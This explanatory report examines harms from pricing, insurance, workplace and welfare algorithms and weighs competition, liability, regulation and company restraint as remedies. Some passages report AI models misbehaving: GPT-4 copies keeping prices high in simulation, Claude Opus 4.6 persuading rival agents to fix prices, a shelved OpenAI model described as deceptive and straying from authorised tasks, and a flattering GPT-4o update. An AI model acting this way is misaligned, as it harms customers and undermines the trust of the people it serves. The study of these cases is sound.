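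Insurers often sent a new notice within days or weeks of a patient winning an appeal, and one patient received 12. When patients appealed again, Acentra disagreed with the insurer 77% of the time. Lipschutz, who works for a group that represents patients, describes an 82-year-old woman in Connecticut who appealed six times in about six weeks while recovering from a broken leg, spending an estimated 20 hours a week on it. After the last denial, she gave up and left the nursing home. Her wounds worsened, and she later lost the leg. It is unclear from her story whether any algorithm was involved, but it shows why so few people appeal.

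Some people gain from tighter review. Medicare's average payment for a nursing-home stay was $16,000 in 2023, so an insurer that avoids unnecessary stays can offer lower premiums or extra benefits. The industry group AHIP told MedCity News (*OIG*, 2026) that the inspector general had ignored how widely these facilities vary in cost and quality. Another industry group called the 2024 data outdated because insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million authorisations.

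Shorter stays are not always harmful either. *Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes*, a study of patients with broken hips, found that Medicare Advantage members stayed about five fewer days and received less therapy per day than similar patients in traditional Medicare at the same nursing homes. The study predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth. A fair test of nH Predict would compare how patients fared with and without it, which UnitedHealth could do from its own records.

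### How programs can learn not to undercut

Insurers have to tell patients when they refuse a claim, but a shopper who pays too much because two sellers have stopped competing receives no notice and may have nobody to sue. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on prices, but pricing programs might keep prices high without any agreement.

Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day if both charge a high price and $6 if both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $14 that day. If the rival never reacts, undercutting is more profitable. If the rival matches the cut the next day and keeps the price low for three days, the first shop gains $4 on the first day and loses $4 on each of the next three. A program that counts future profit would learn to keep the high price.

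Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues tested whether programs would discover this for themselves in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated a market with two sellers, each using a simple learning program:

1. The program looks at the prices both sellers charged in the previous round.
2. For each price it could charge next, it has an estimate of the long-run profit.
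3. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.
4. It observes the profit and adjusts its estimate.

The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate, but their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This response shows that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, and had not merely failed to learn that a lower price would sell more.

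Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average in one typical version, or 97 years if the sellers changed prices every hour. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the real rival might behave differently from the simulated one. Profits also fell as sellers were added, to 64% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with three sellers and 56% with four. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin have argued that some apparent collusion occurs because programs stop experimenting too early. Customers would pay the high price either way, but a regulator might be able to fix the problem by making the programs experiment more.

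### German petrol stations

Software may raise profits simply by responding faster to demand. A petrol station that raises its price before a holiday weekend and lowers it on a quiet Tuesday can earn more without competing any less. To tell whether profits rose for this reason or because competition weakened, researchers need to compare places where only one of the explanations could apply.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied prices at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce that they had adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and quicker reactions to rivals. They then measured margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost.

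| Local market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| No nearby rival | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | About 28% higher |

The 28% figure comes from the study's 2020 working version. Margins did not rise at stations with no rival, even though their customers also drive more at weekends, which suggests that faster response to demand does not explain the increase. Where two stations competed, margins took about a year to rise after both adopted pricing programs, which is consistent with the programs learning how their rival reacts.

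A 28% increase in a station's margin raises the price of fuel by a much smaller percentage. If a station earned 8 cents a litre before, it would earn a little over 10 cents afterwards, adding about €1 to the price of a 50-litre tank. The study is good evidence from real markets, but the researchers could have wrongly identified some stations as using the software, and they couldn't inspect the software to see what it had learned.

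Software can also raise prices without learning to punish anyone. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied online sellers of allergy medicines in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. Some sellers could change prices within the hour, while others did so once a week. A slow seller gains little by cutting its price if a fast one will undercut it almost at once, so it charges more. Brown and MacKay estimated that this raised average prices to about 5% above the usual competitive level, even though each seller was only looking after its own profit.

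### RealPage and American rents

RealPage, a Texas software company, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their leases and that its software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. In the German case, by contrast, nobody alleged that stations shared confidential information.

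The earlier example of a landlord with 100 flats shows why landlords would earn more by coordinating. If she alone raises the rent from $1,000 to $1,100, five of her 95 tenants leave and she takes in $99,000. If nearby landlords raise their rents too, her tenants have fewer cheap flats to move to, so perhaps only one leaves and she takes in $103,400.

RealPage replied that landlords could reject its recommendations and that the software also recommended lower rents when flats were empty. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found support for this defence in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, which covers 2005 to 2019. Buildings that used pricing software raised rents more than others in good times, but lowered them and kept more flats occupied in bad times. Tenants who signed leases in a downturn probably gained.

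Calder-Wang and Kim then tested whether each landlord was maximising only its own profit or whether landlords using the same software were also considering one another's profits. The second explanation fitted the rents better. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of a typical affected flat. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at about $70 a month. Both figures depend on a model of how tenants choose flats, since nobody can observe what the same landlords would have charged without the software.

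In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage, which paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing. The company agreed to stop using private data from a landlord's competitors to recommend rents, though it can still train its models on such data that are at least a year old. It also agreed to redesign features that limited rent cuts and to accept a monitor. In a separate lawsuit by tenants, landlords agreed to pay more than $140 million in total. The settlements leave untested in court the innocent explanation that the software's main benefit was faster response to demand. The new terms may help researchers test it, because if it is right, RealPage's customers should lose little by giving up their rivals' data.

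### Language models that set prices

Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds because they started with no prior knowledge, whereas a chatbot has been trained on text that discusses price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put GPT-4 in a similar simulated market. Two copies, each told to maximise long-run profit, were charging well above the competitive price within 300 rounds. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting increases sales than when they stressed protecting profit, although neither version mentioned collusion. The models' written plans included the risk of starting a price war as a concern.

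In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machine businesses, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its three competitors to charge the same prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Human managers who did this would be breaking the law, and their messages would be strong evidence against them. If two models avoided undercutting each other without exchanging messages, a court would have much less evidence to examine.

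These markets had few sellers and simulated customers. They make the German result easier to believe because they show that a current model would not need a century of practice, but they do not measure how often shops that set prices with chatbots overcharge customers.

### Managers who use software to manage

*Algorithmic management* means using software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to set pay for it. In *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported on a survey of more than 6,000 managers. About 90% of the American managers said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition included ordinary scheduling software, so these figures do not show what share of workers are supervised by algorithms.

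Most of the managers thought the tools improved their own decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. Twenty-eight percent said it was unclear who was accountable when a tool made a bad decision, and 27 percent could not easily follow its reasoning. A similar share thought the tools did not adequately protect workers' health. Managers have some reason to speak well of systems they use, so their concerns are more persuasive than their praise. The survey did not ask the people being managed.

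Amazon's warehouses are the most closely studied example. Workers scan each item they handle, so software can calculate how fast they work and how long they pause. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”*, a December 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee, found that in each of the previous seven years Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses.

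Comparing injury rates cannot establish whether the targets are to blame, because Amazon also differs from its rivals in its use of robots and in how many new workers it hires. The committee obtained better evidence from inside the company. An Amazon team studied a period in the pandemic when managers stopped disciplining people for working too slowly, and concluded that the pause had reduced injuries. The team recommended making the change permanent, but senior managers declined. Another internal study found that the risk of a back injury rose with the number of items a worker picked in a shift.

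Amazon called the committee's report misleading and out of date. The company said that it does not set fixed quotas, that its injury rate had fallen by 28% since 2019, and that a later internal review had found the first team's analysis flawed. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the data behind both analyses. In *Pain Points* (2023), Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto reported that 41% of the 1,484 Amazon workers they surveyed had been injured there. That is consistent with the committee's account, but injured workers may have been more likely to respond.

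Automation has also made some of this work safer. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots, and found about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones in those with robots. Robots do much of the heavy lifting and walking, which leaves people repeating the same movements at a faster pace. Customers also get their parcels sooner and probably for less. A lower target might keep most of those benefits while reducing the strain on workers, but customers who would accept slower delivery for that reason have no way to tell Amazon.

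### Pay for ride-hailing drivers

For years Uber paid British drivers mainly by time and distance and took a fixed share of the fare, usually 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns, Jake Stein and colleagues examined the change using records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. Hourly pay fell after the change, drivers spent more time waiting, and differences between drivers grew. Uber's typical share rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half.

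Uber disputed the figures. The drivers had volunteered their records, so they may not have been typical, and the study had no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system. An increase in the number of Uber drivers could also explain the longer waits and lower hourly pay. It does not so easily explain Uber's larger share of each fare, because Uber's algorithm sets both the fare and the pay.

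Other studies found benefits from pricing by algorithm. In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Juan Camilo Castillo used Uber's data from Houston to estimate the effects of raising fares at busy times instead of keeping them constant. For every $100 of fares, passengers gained about $3.60, mainly because they could get a car when they most wanted one. Drivers lost about $1, and Uber lost about 50 cents in current profit. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Keith Chen, Judith Chevalier and colleagues estimated that drivers benefited more than twice as much from choosing their own hours as they would have from a less flexible arrangement.

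The British and Houston results are compatible because they concern different uses of an algorithm. Raising fares when cars are scarce attracts drivers to where people are waiting. Setting pay separately from the fare lets a company find the lowest amount a driver will accept for a particular trip and keep the difference. A driver with a few seconds to decide whether to take a job can see what it pays, but she cannot easily find out whether another driver would have received more.

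| Use | Claim | Evidence grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Medicare Advantage insurers refuse some care that Medicare covers | Moderate | A random sample of denials, and consistent results from independent appeals |
| Insurance | nH Predict causes wrongful refusals | Weak | An untested allegation, which the company denies |
| Prices | Pricing software raises margins when local rivals all adopt it | Moderate | One careful study of German petrol stations |
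| Prices | RealPage's software raised rents through coordination | Moderate | One study of actual rents, which relies on a model of the market |
| Prices | Language models keep prices high without being told to collude | Weak | Simulations only |
| Work | Amazon's speed targets cause injuries | Weak | Internal analyses that the company disputes, and workers' own reports |
| Work | Uber's dynamic pricing reduced British drivers' pay | Weak | Records from volunteers before and after the change, with no comparison group |
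| Work | Raising fares at busy times benefits passengers at a small cost to drivers | Moderate | One study of Uber's data from Houston, which relies on a model |

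## Is corporate control the cause, and what corrects the harm?

Governments, which have no shareholders, also use software to decide who receives money and who must pay it back. If public systems harm people in much the same way as company systems do, corporate control cannot be the whole explanation. Cases from Australia and the Netherlands are a good test because official inquiries could question ministers and civil servants about them.

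### Robodebt

Australian law ties each fortnight's welfare payment to what the person earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the government approved a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover past overpayments. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led a royal commission into it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints her overview of how it worked:

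1. A computer compared the earnings a person had declared with the total that employers had reported to the tax office.
2. If the two differed, the welfare department sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, or agreed with the employer's total, the computer spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
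4. Where the average was higher than the person could earn without losing benefit, the computer recorded a debt and could add a 10% penalty.
5. The department took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or called in debt collectors.

A student might work for half the year, earning $1,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing, then study for the other half, earning nothing and receiving $500 a fortnight in benefits. Averaging would record her as earning $500 every fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $400, the system would calculate that she had been overpaid $50 in each of the 13 fortnights she studied. She would owe $650 plus a $65 penalty, although she had claimed exactly what the law allowed. An expert witness to the commission explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially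 exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, staff had investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the pilots, so officials could have foreseen that the computer would average most people's incomes. By late January 2017 it had created debts this way for 76% of those in the online system, or 99,404 people. They could disprove the debts with payslips up to five years old, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

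The government had been warned. In 2014 its own lawyers doubted that averaging was legal, and the proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. Members of an appeals tribunal later cancelled individual debts because an average proves nothing about a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages in others, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. The national ombudsman investigated and reported that the debts were accurate. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court.

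The Australian government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, bringing the total cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Ministers had expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. The money could not repair all the harm, since some people had gone hungry and some had died by suicide.

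None of this required AI. In MIT Sloan Management Review, Lindebaum, Moser and colleagues say the scheme was based on a belief that removing human judgement would make decisions fairer as well as cheaper. But the old reviewers could telephone an employer, and the computer could not.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards nurseries and childminders, and for years it checked most claims only afterwards. A parliamentary inquiry, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), shows how those checks ruined families:

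1. When parliament set up the benefits system in 2005, it left out a clause allowing exceptions in cases of hardship. The cabinet wanted the tax office to run like a machine.
2. In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang had claimed other benefits using fake addresses, the tax office received €25 million for extra checks. It had to recoup that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits.
3. A self-learning model, trained on correct and incorrect applications, picked out suspicious ones for staff to check by hand. One of its indicators was Dutch citizenship.
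4. Where staff suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, they also stopped payments to whole groups of its customers before investigating them individually.
5. If a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay part of her own contribution, the tax office reclaimed the whole year's allowance.
6. It refused personal repayment plans to parents it accused of gross negligence, and could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes.

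Under the fifth step, a mother who had received €10,000 and left €200 of her own contribution unpaid would have to repay the full €10,000. Poorer parents received larger allowances, so they faced the largest demands. In 2009 a government lawyer advised that the tax office could reclaim less. The tax office chose the harsher reading of the law, and the highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Parents who objected waited a long time for an answer, and the reviewers were not independent of the people who made the original decision.

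The model played a smaller part in this than some accounts of the scandal suggest. It could select a family for checks, and the Dutch data protection authority found its use of nationality discriminatory. But officials set the repayment rule, and a parent whose benefits were stopped in a mass stoppage might never have had a high risk score. A more accurate model would have led to checks on fewer innocent parents, but the punishment for a missing signature would have been just as harsh.

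Compensation has gone badly too. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a report in NRC, a Dutch newspaper, that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. Each received €30,000 or more, so the mistake cost at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for real victims. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026) shows that the government was still settling claims for additional damages in September 2026, nearly seven years after the harshest rule ended.

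### What the public and company cases share

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance | Nursing-home care under Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Most of A$1.7 billion in savings | €25 million recouped each year | Stays within 1% of naviHealth's forecast |
| Who had to prove the case | Recipients, from old payslips | Parents, from complete records | Patients, by appealing |
| Why appeals gave little protection | The department ignored the tribunal's reasoning | The highest court backed the tax office | Insurers often sent a new notice after losing |

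A second Dutch inquiry blamed the savings target directly. According to the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), money recovered from benefits gave agencies a reason to look for fraud even where there was none. UnitedHealth's critics make almost the same complaint about the insurer, which saves money when it ends a patient's stay.

So a target, a reversed burden of proof and a weak appeals process can do great damage in a public system with no shareholders. This counts against critics who treat private ownership as the root of the problem, and supports those who object to narrow targets wherever they occur. However, these two cases are famous because they went so badly, so they cannot show whether public systems fail more or less often than private ones.

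Ownership still matters. A firm keeps what it saves, whereas no Australian official received a share of the false debts. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), by Gupta, Howell and colleagues, estimated that short-stay patients in American nursing homes were about 11% more likely to die within 90 days if a private equity firm owned the home. Private equity firms usually aim to resell a business within a few years. Most of the other homes in the comparison were also businesses, so the study suggests that a stronger profit motive can lead to more deaths. It didn't involve AI, though, and an algorithm might make that motive more or less dangerous.

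Firms are also harder to investigate. Holmes's commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses in under a year. More than two years after the nH Predict lawsuit began, UnitedHealth had handed over about 5,500 documents. Public ownership allowed a new government to investigate the Australian department thoroughly, although it hadn't made the department honest.

In one respect, firms are easier to correct than public bodies. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons pointed out that the money came from taxpayers and would return to the budget that finances the tax office. A fine on a company comes out of its profits. Customers can also sometimes leave a company, but taxpayers cannot choose another tax office.

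### Competition

A ChatGPT user who dislikes an answer can try another company's chatbot within minutes. The risk of losing users may have helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days, although bad publicity and the company's own standards could also explain the decision.

A product is much harder to leave when its value depends on who else uses it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American university students what they would accept to give up an app for four weeks. On average, they wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. But they would have paid $28 for all the students at their university, themselves included, to leave TikTok together, and $10 for the same with Instagram. Many of these students therefore used an app they would have preferred nobody to have.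 Even fierce competition between TikTok and Instagram doesn't solve this problem, because students who switch need their friends to switch too.

Members of Medicare Advantage plans can change insurer each year, but few learn how an insurer treats nursing-home stays until they need one. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that members in their last year of life moved to traditional Medicare at more than twice the rate of other members. Leaving by then can be expensive, because traditional Medicare doesn't cover all charges. Many patients buy a separate policy to cover the rest, but in most states insurers can turn down sick applicants who apply late.

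Competition therefore prevents some harms that customers notice early and can escape, but it does not compensate people already hurt. It neither protected nor compensated Frances Walter, and it does little for a tenant whose nearby landlords all use the same pricing software.

### Liability

Lawsuits can make a firm pay, and sometimes the product changes as well.

| Case | Filed | Outcome | Change to the product |
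|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | November 2023 | No trial by September 2026 | None ordered |
| New Mexico against Meta | December 2023 | $942 million, which Meta said it would appeal | The court ordered a less addictive design and limits on hours for under-17s |
| RealPage | August 2024 | Settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, with no fine | The company agreed to stop using rivals' recent private data |
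| Character.AI | October 2024 | Settled in January 2026 | The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025 |

A mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company restricted teenagers' chats about 13 months after the lawsuit was filed. By then regulators and members of Congress were also pressing the company, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive.

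These cases took one to three years to get this far. Although that is quick for a court, it is a long wait for a patient in a nursing home. K.G.M. began using Instagram as a child and was 20 when she won her verdict. The sums are now large enough for companies to notice, but Meta's settlements of up to $18 billion equal about one month of its 2025 revenue.

Court records and settlements show that some people have won compensation through liability claims after being harmed. Liability has probably also made a few products safer, but nobody has published a comparison of how teenagers or tenants fared before and after the changes. People who never learn that software was involved, or whose losses are too small to interest a lawyer, usually get nothing.

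### Regulation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect them. The right has exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can generally demand human intervention and contest the result.

The word "solely" causes difficulty because a firm can have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends and then argue that a human decided. Uber tried this argument against drivers whose accounts it had closed for suspected fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in several cases, finding the human role little more than symbolic. The law had not prevented the dismissals, and the drivers won about two and a half years after going to court. They could not earn money through the app in the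 meantime.

The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter for companies such as Uber. A human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand a written explanation and a review. The directive also bans platforms from using software to infer workers' emotional states. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so there is no evidence yet of their effects. The rules do not cover Amazon's warehouse staff, who don't work through a platform, or Uber's drivers in Britain.

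The EU's AI Act requires risk management, human oversight and record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and pricing health insurance. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and member governments backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Because the duties have not yet taken effect, they have not prevented any harm or compensated anyone for it.

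American states have moved faster on particular problems. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary on an algorithm's output alone. A qualified clinician must make the decision. But federal law largely stops states from regulating Medicare Advantage, so the rule would not have helped Walter even if she had lived in California. New York has banned landlords from using software to coordinate rents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. That ban would not cover two shops whose separate programs each learned not to undercut the other, because the shops would have no shared algorithm and no agreement.

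Medicare's rules offer a rough check on whether such laws work. Since January 2024, insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. That June, naviHealth denied 14% of requests for nursing home admission, compared with 12.6% at UnitedHealth in 2022. The figures cover different groups of insurers and only admissions, but they don't suggest that the rules quickly reduced denials.

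The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, can use its existing powers without waiting for new legislation. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Subpoenas collect evidence and do not compensate anyone, but a company that expects to show its incident reports to a regulator has more reason to act on them.

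A rule that only requires disclosure might still change what companies do. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that after Britain made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European ones. But wrongly refused care is much harder to measure than emissions, so a similar rule for AI would first need an agreed list of what to count.

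### Company restraint

Firms sometimes withhold a model without being ordered to. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

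The decision probably prevented some harm, since the public never used the model. Outsiders cannot estimate how much harm, because the evidence comes from OpenAI and press reports. The decision also fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode to block launches over a model's behaviour. But caution also served the company's interests, since businesses would not want to pay for an agent that deceives them. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in November.

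A firm finds it harder to restrain itself when it would profit from the harm and other people would suffer it, as CVS's reluctance to require fewer authorisations suggests.

Saeri and colleagues studied whether large companies acknowledge that AI carries risks. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000, and collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked each passage that acknowledged any of 24 risks, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and people checked the results. To estimate figures for the top 1,000, the researchers counted each randomly chosen company nine times.

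Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. An estimated 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, give or take about eight percentage points.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
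| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| Competitive pressure to neglect safety | 0% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

Companies were therefore least likely to mention several of the harms that most concern critics of corporate AI. The researchers also compared these figures with ratings from 272 experts and found no clear relationship between how severe a risk was rated and how often companies acknowledged it. Among 13 developers of general-purpose models, 11 mentioned discrimination but only two mentioned misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its designers' or users' goals.

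A company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, and its lawyers may advise against admitting one, so silence does not prove neglect. Acknowledging a risk may also reveal little about what a company is doing about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to tell which risk it addressed. The sample also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was listed on a stock exchange when it was drawn in December 2025. The study shows that outsiders can learn little from what firms publish, which makes it hard to rely on their restraint.

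| Claim | Evidence grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Savings targets with weak appeals can cause grave harm without a profit motive | Moderate | Consistent findings from official inquiries in two countries |
| A profit motive makes harm from algorithms worse | Weak | One good study of nursing-home ownership, which did not involve algorithms |
| Competition prevents harms that customers notice and can escape | Weak | Single episodes with other possible causes |
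| Competition protects people who cannot easily leave | Moderate evidence against | Students' valuations of social media, and late departures from Medicare Advantage |
| Liability pays some people after the harm | Moderate | Consistent observation of verdicts and settlements |
| Liability makes products safer | Weak | Several products changed, but nobody has measured the results |
| Regulation prevents harm from company algorithms | Weak | A few court victories after the harm, and many rules too new to judge |
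| Company restraint prevents harm | Weak | OpenAI's own account of one model, and vague disclosures elsewhere |
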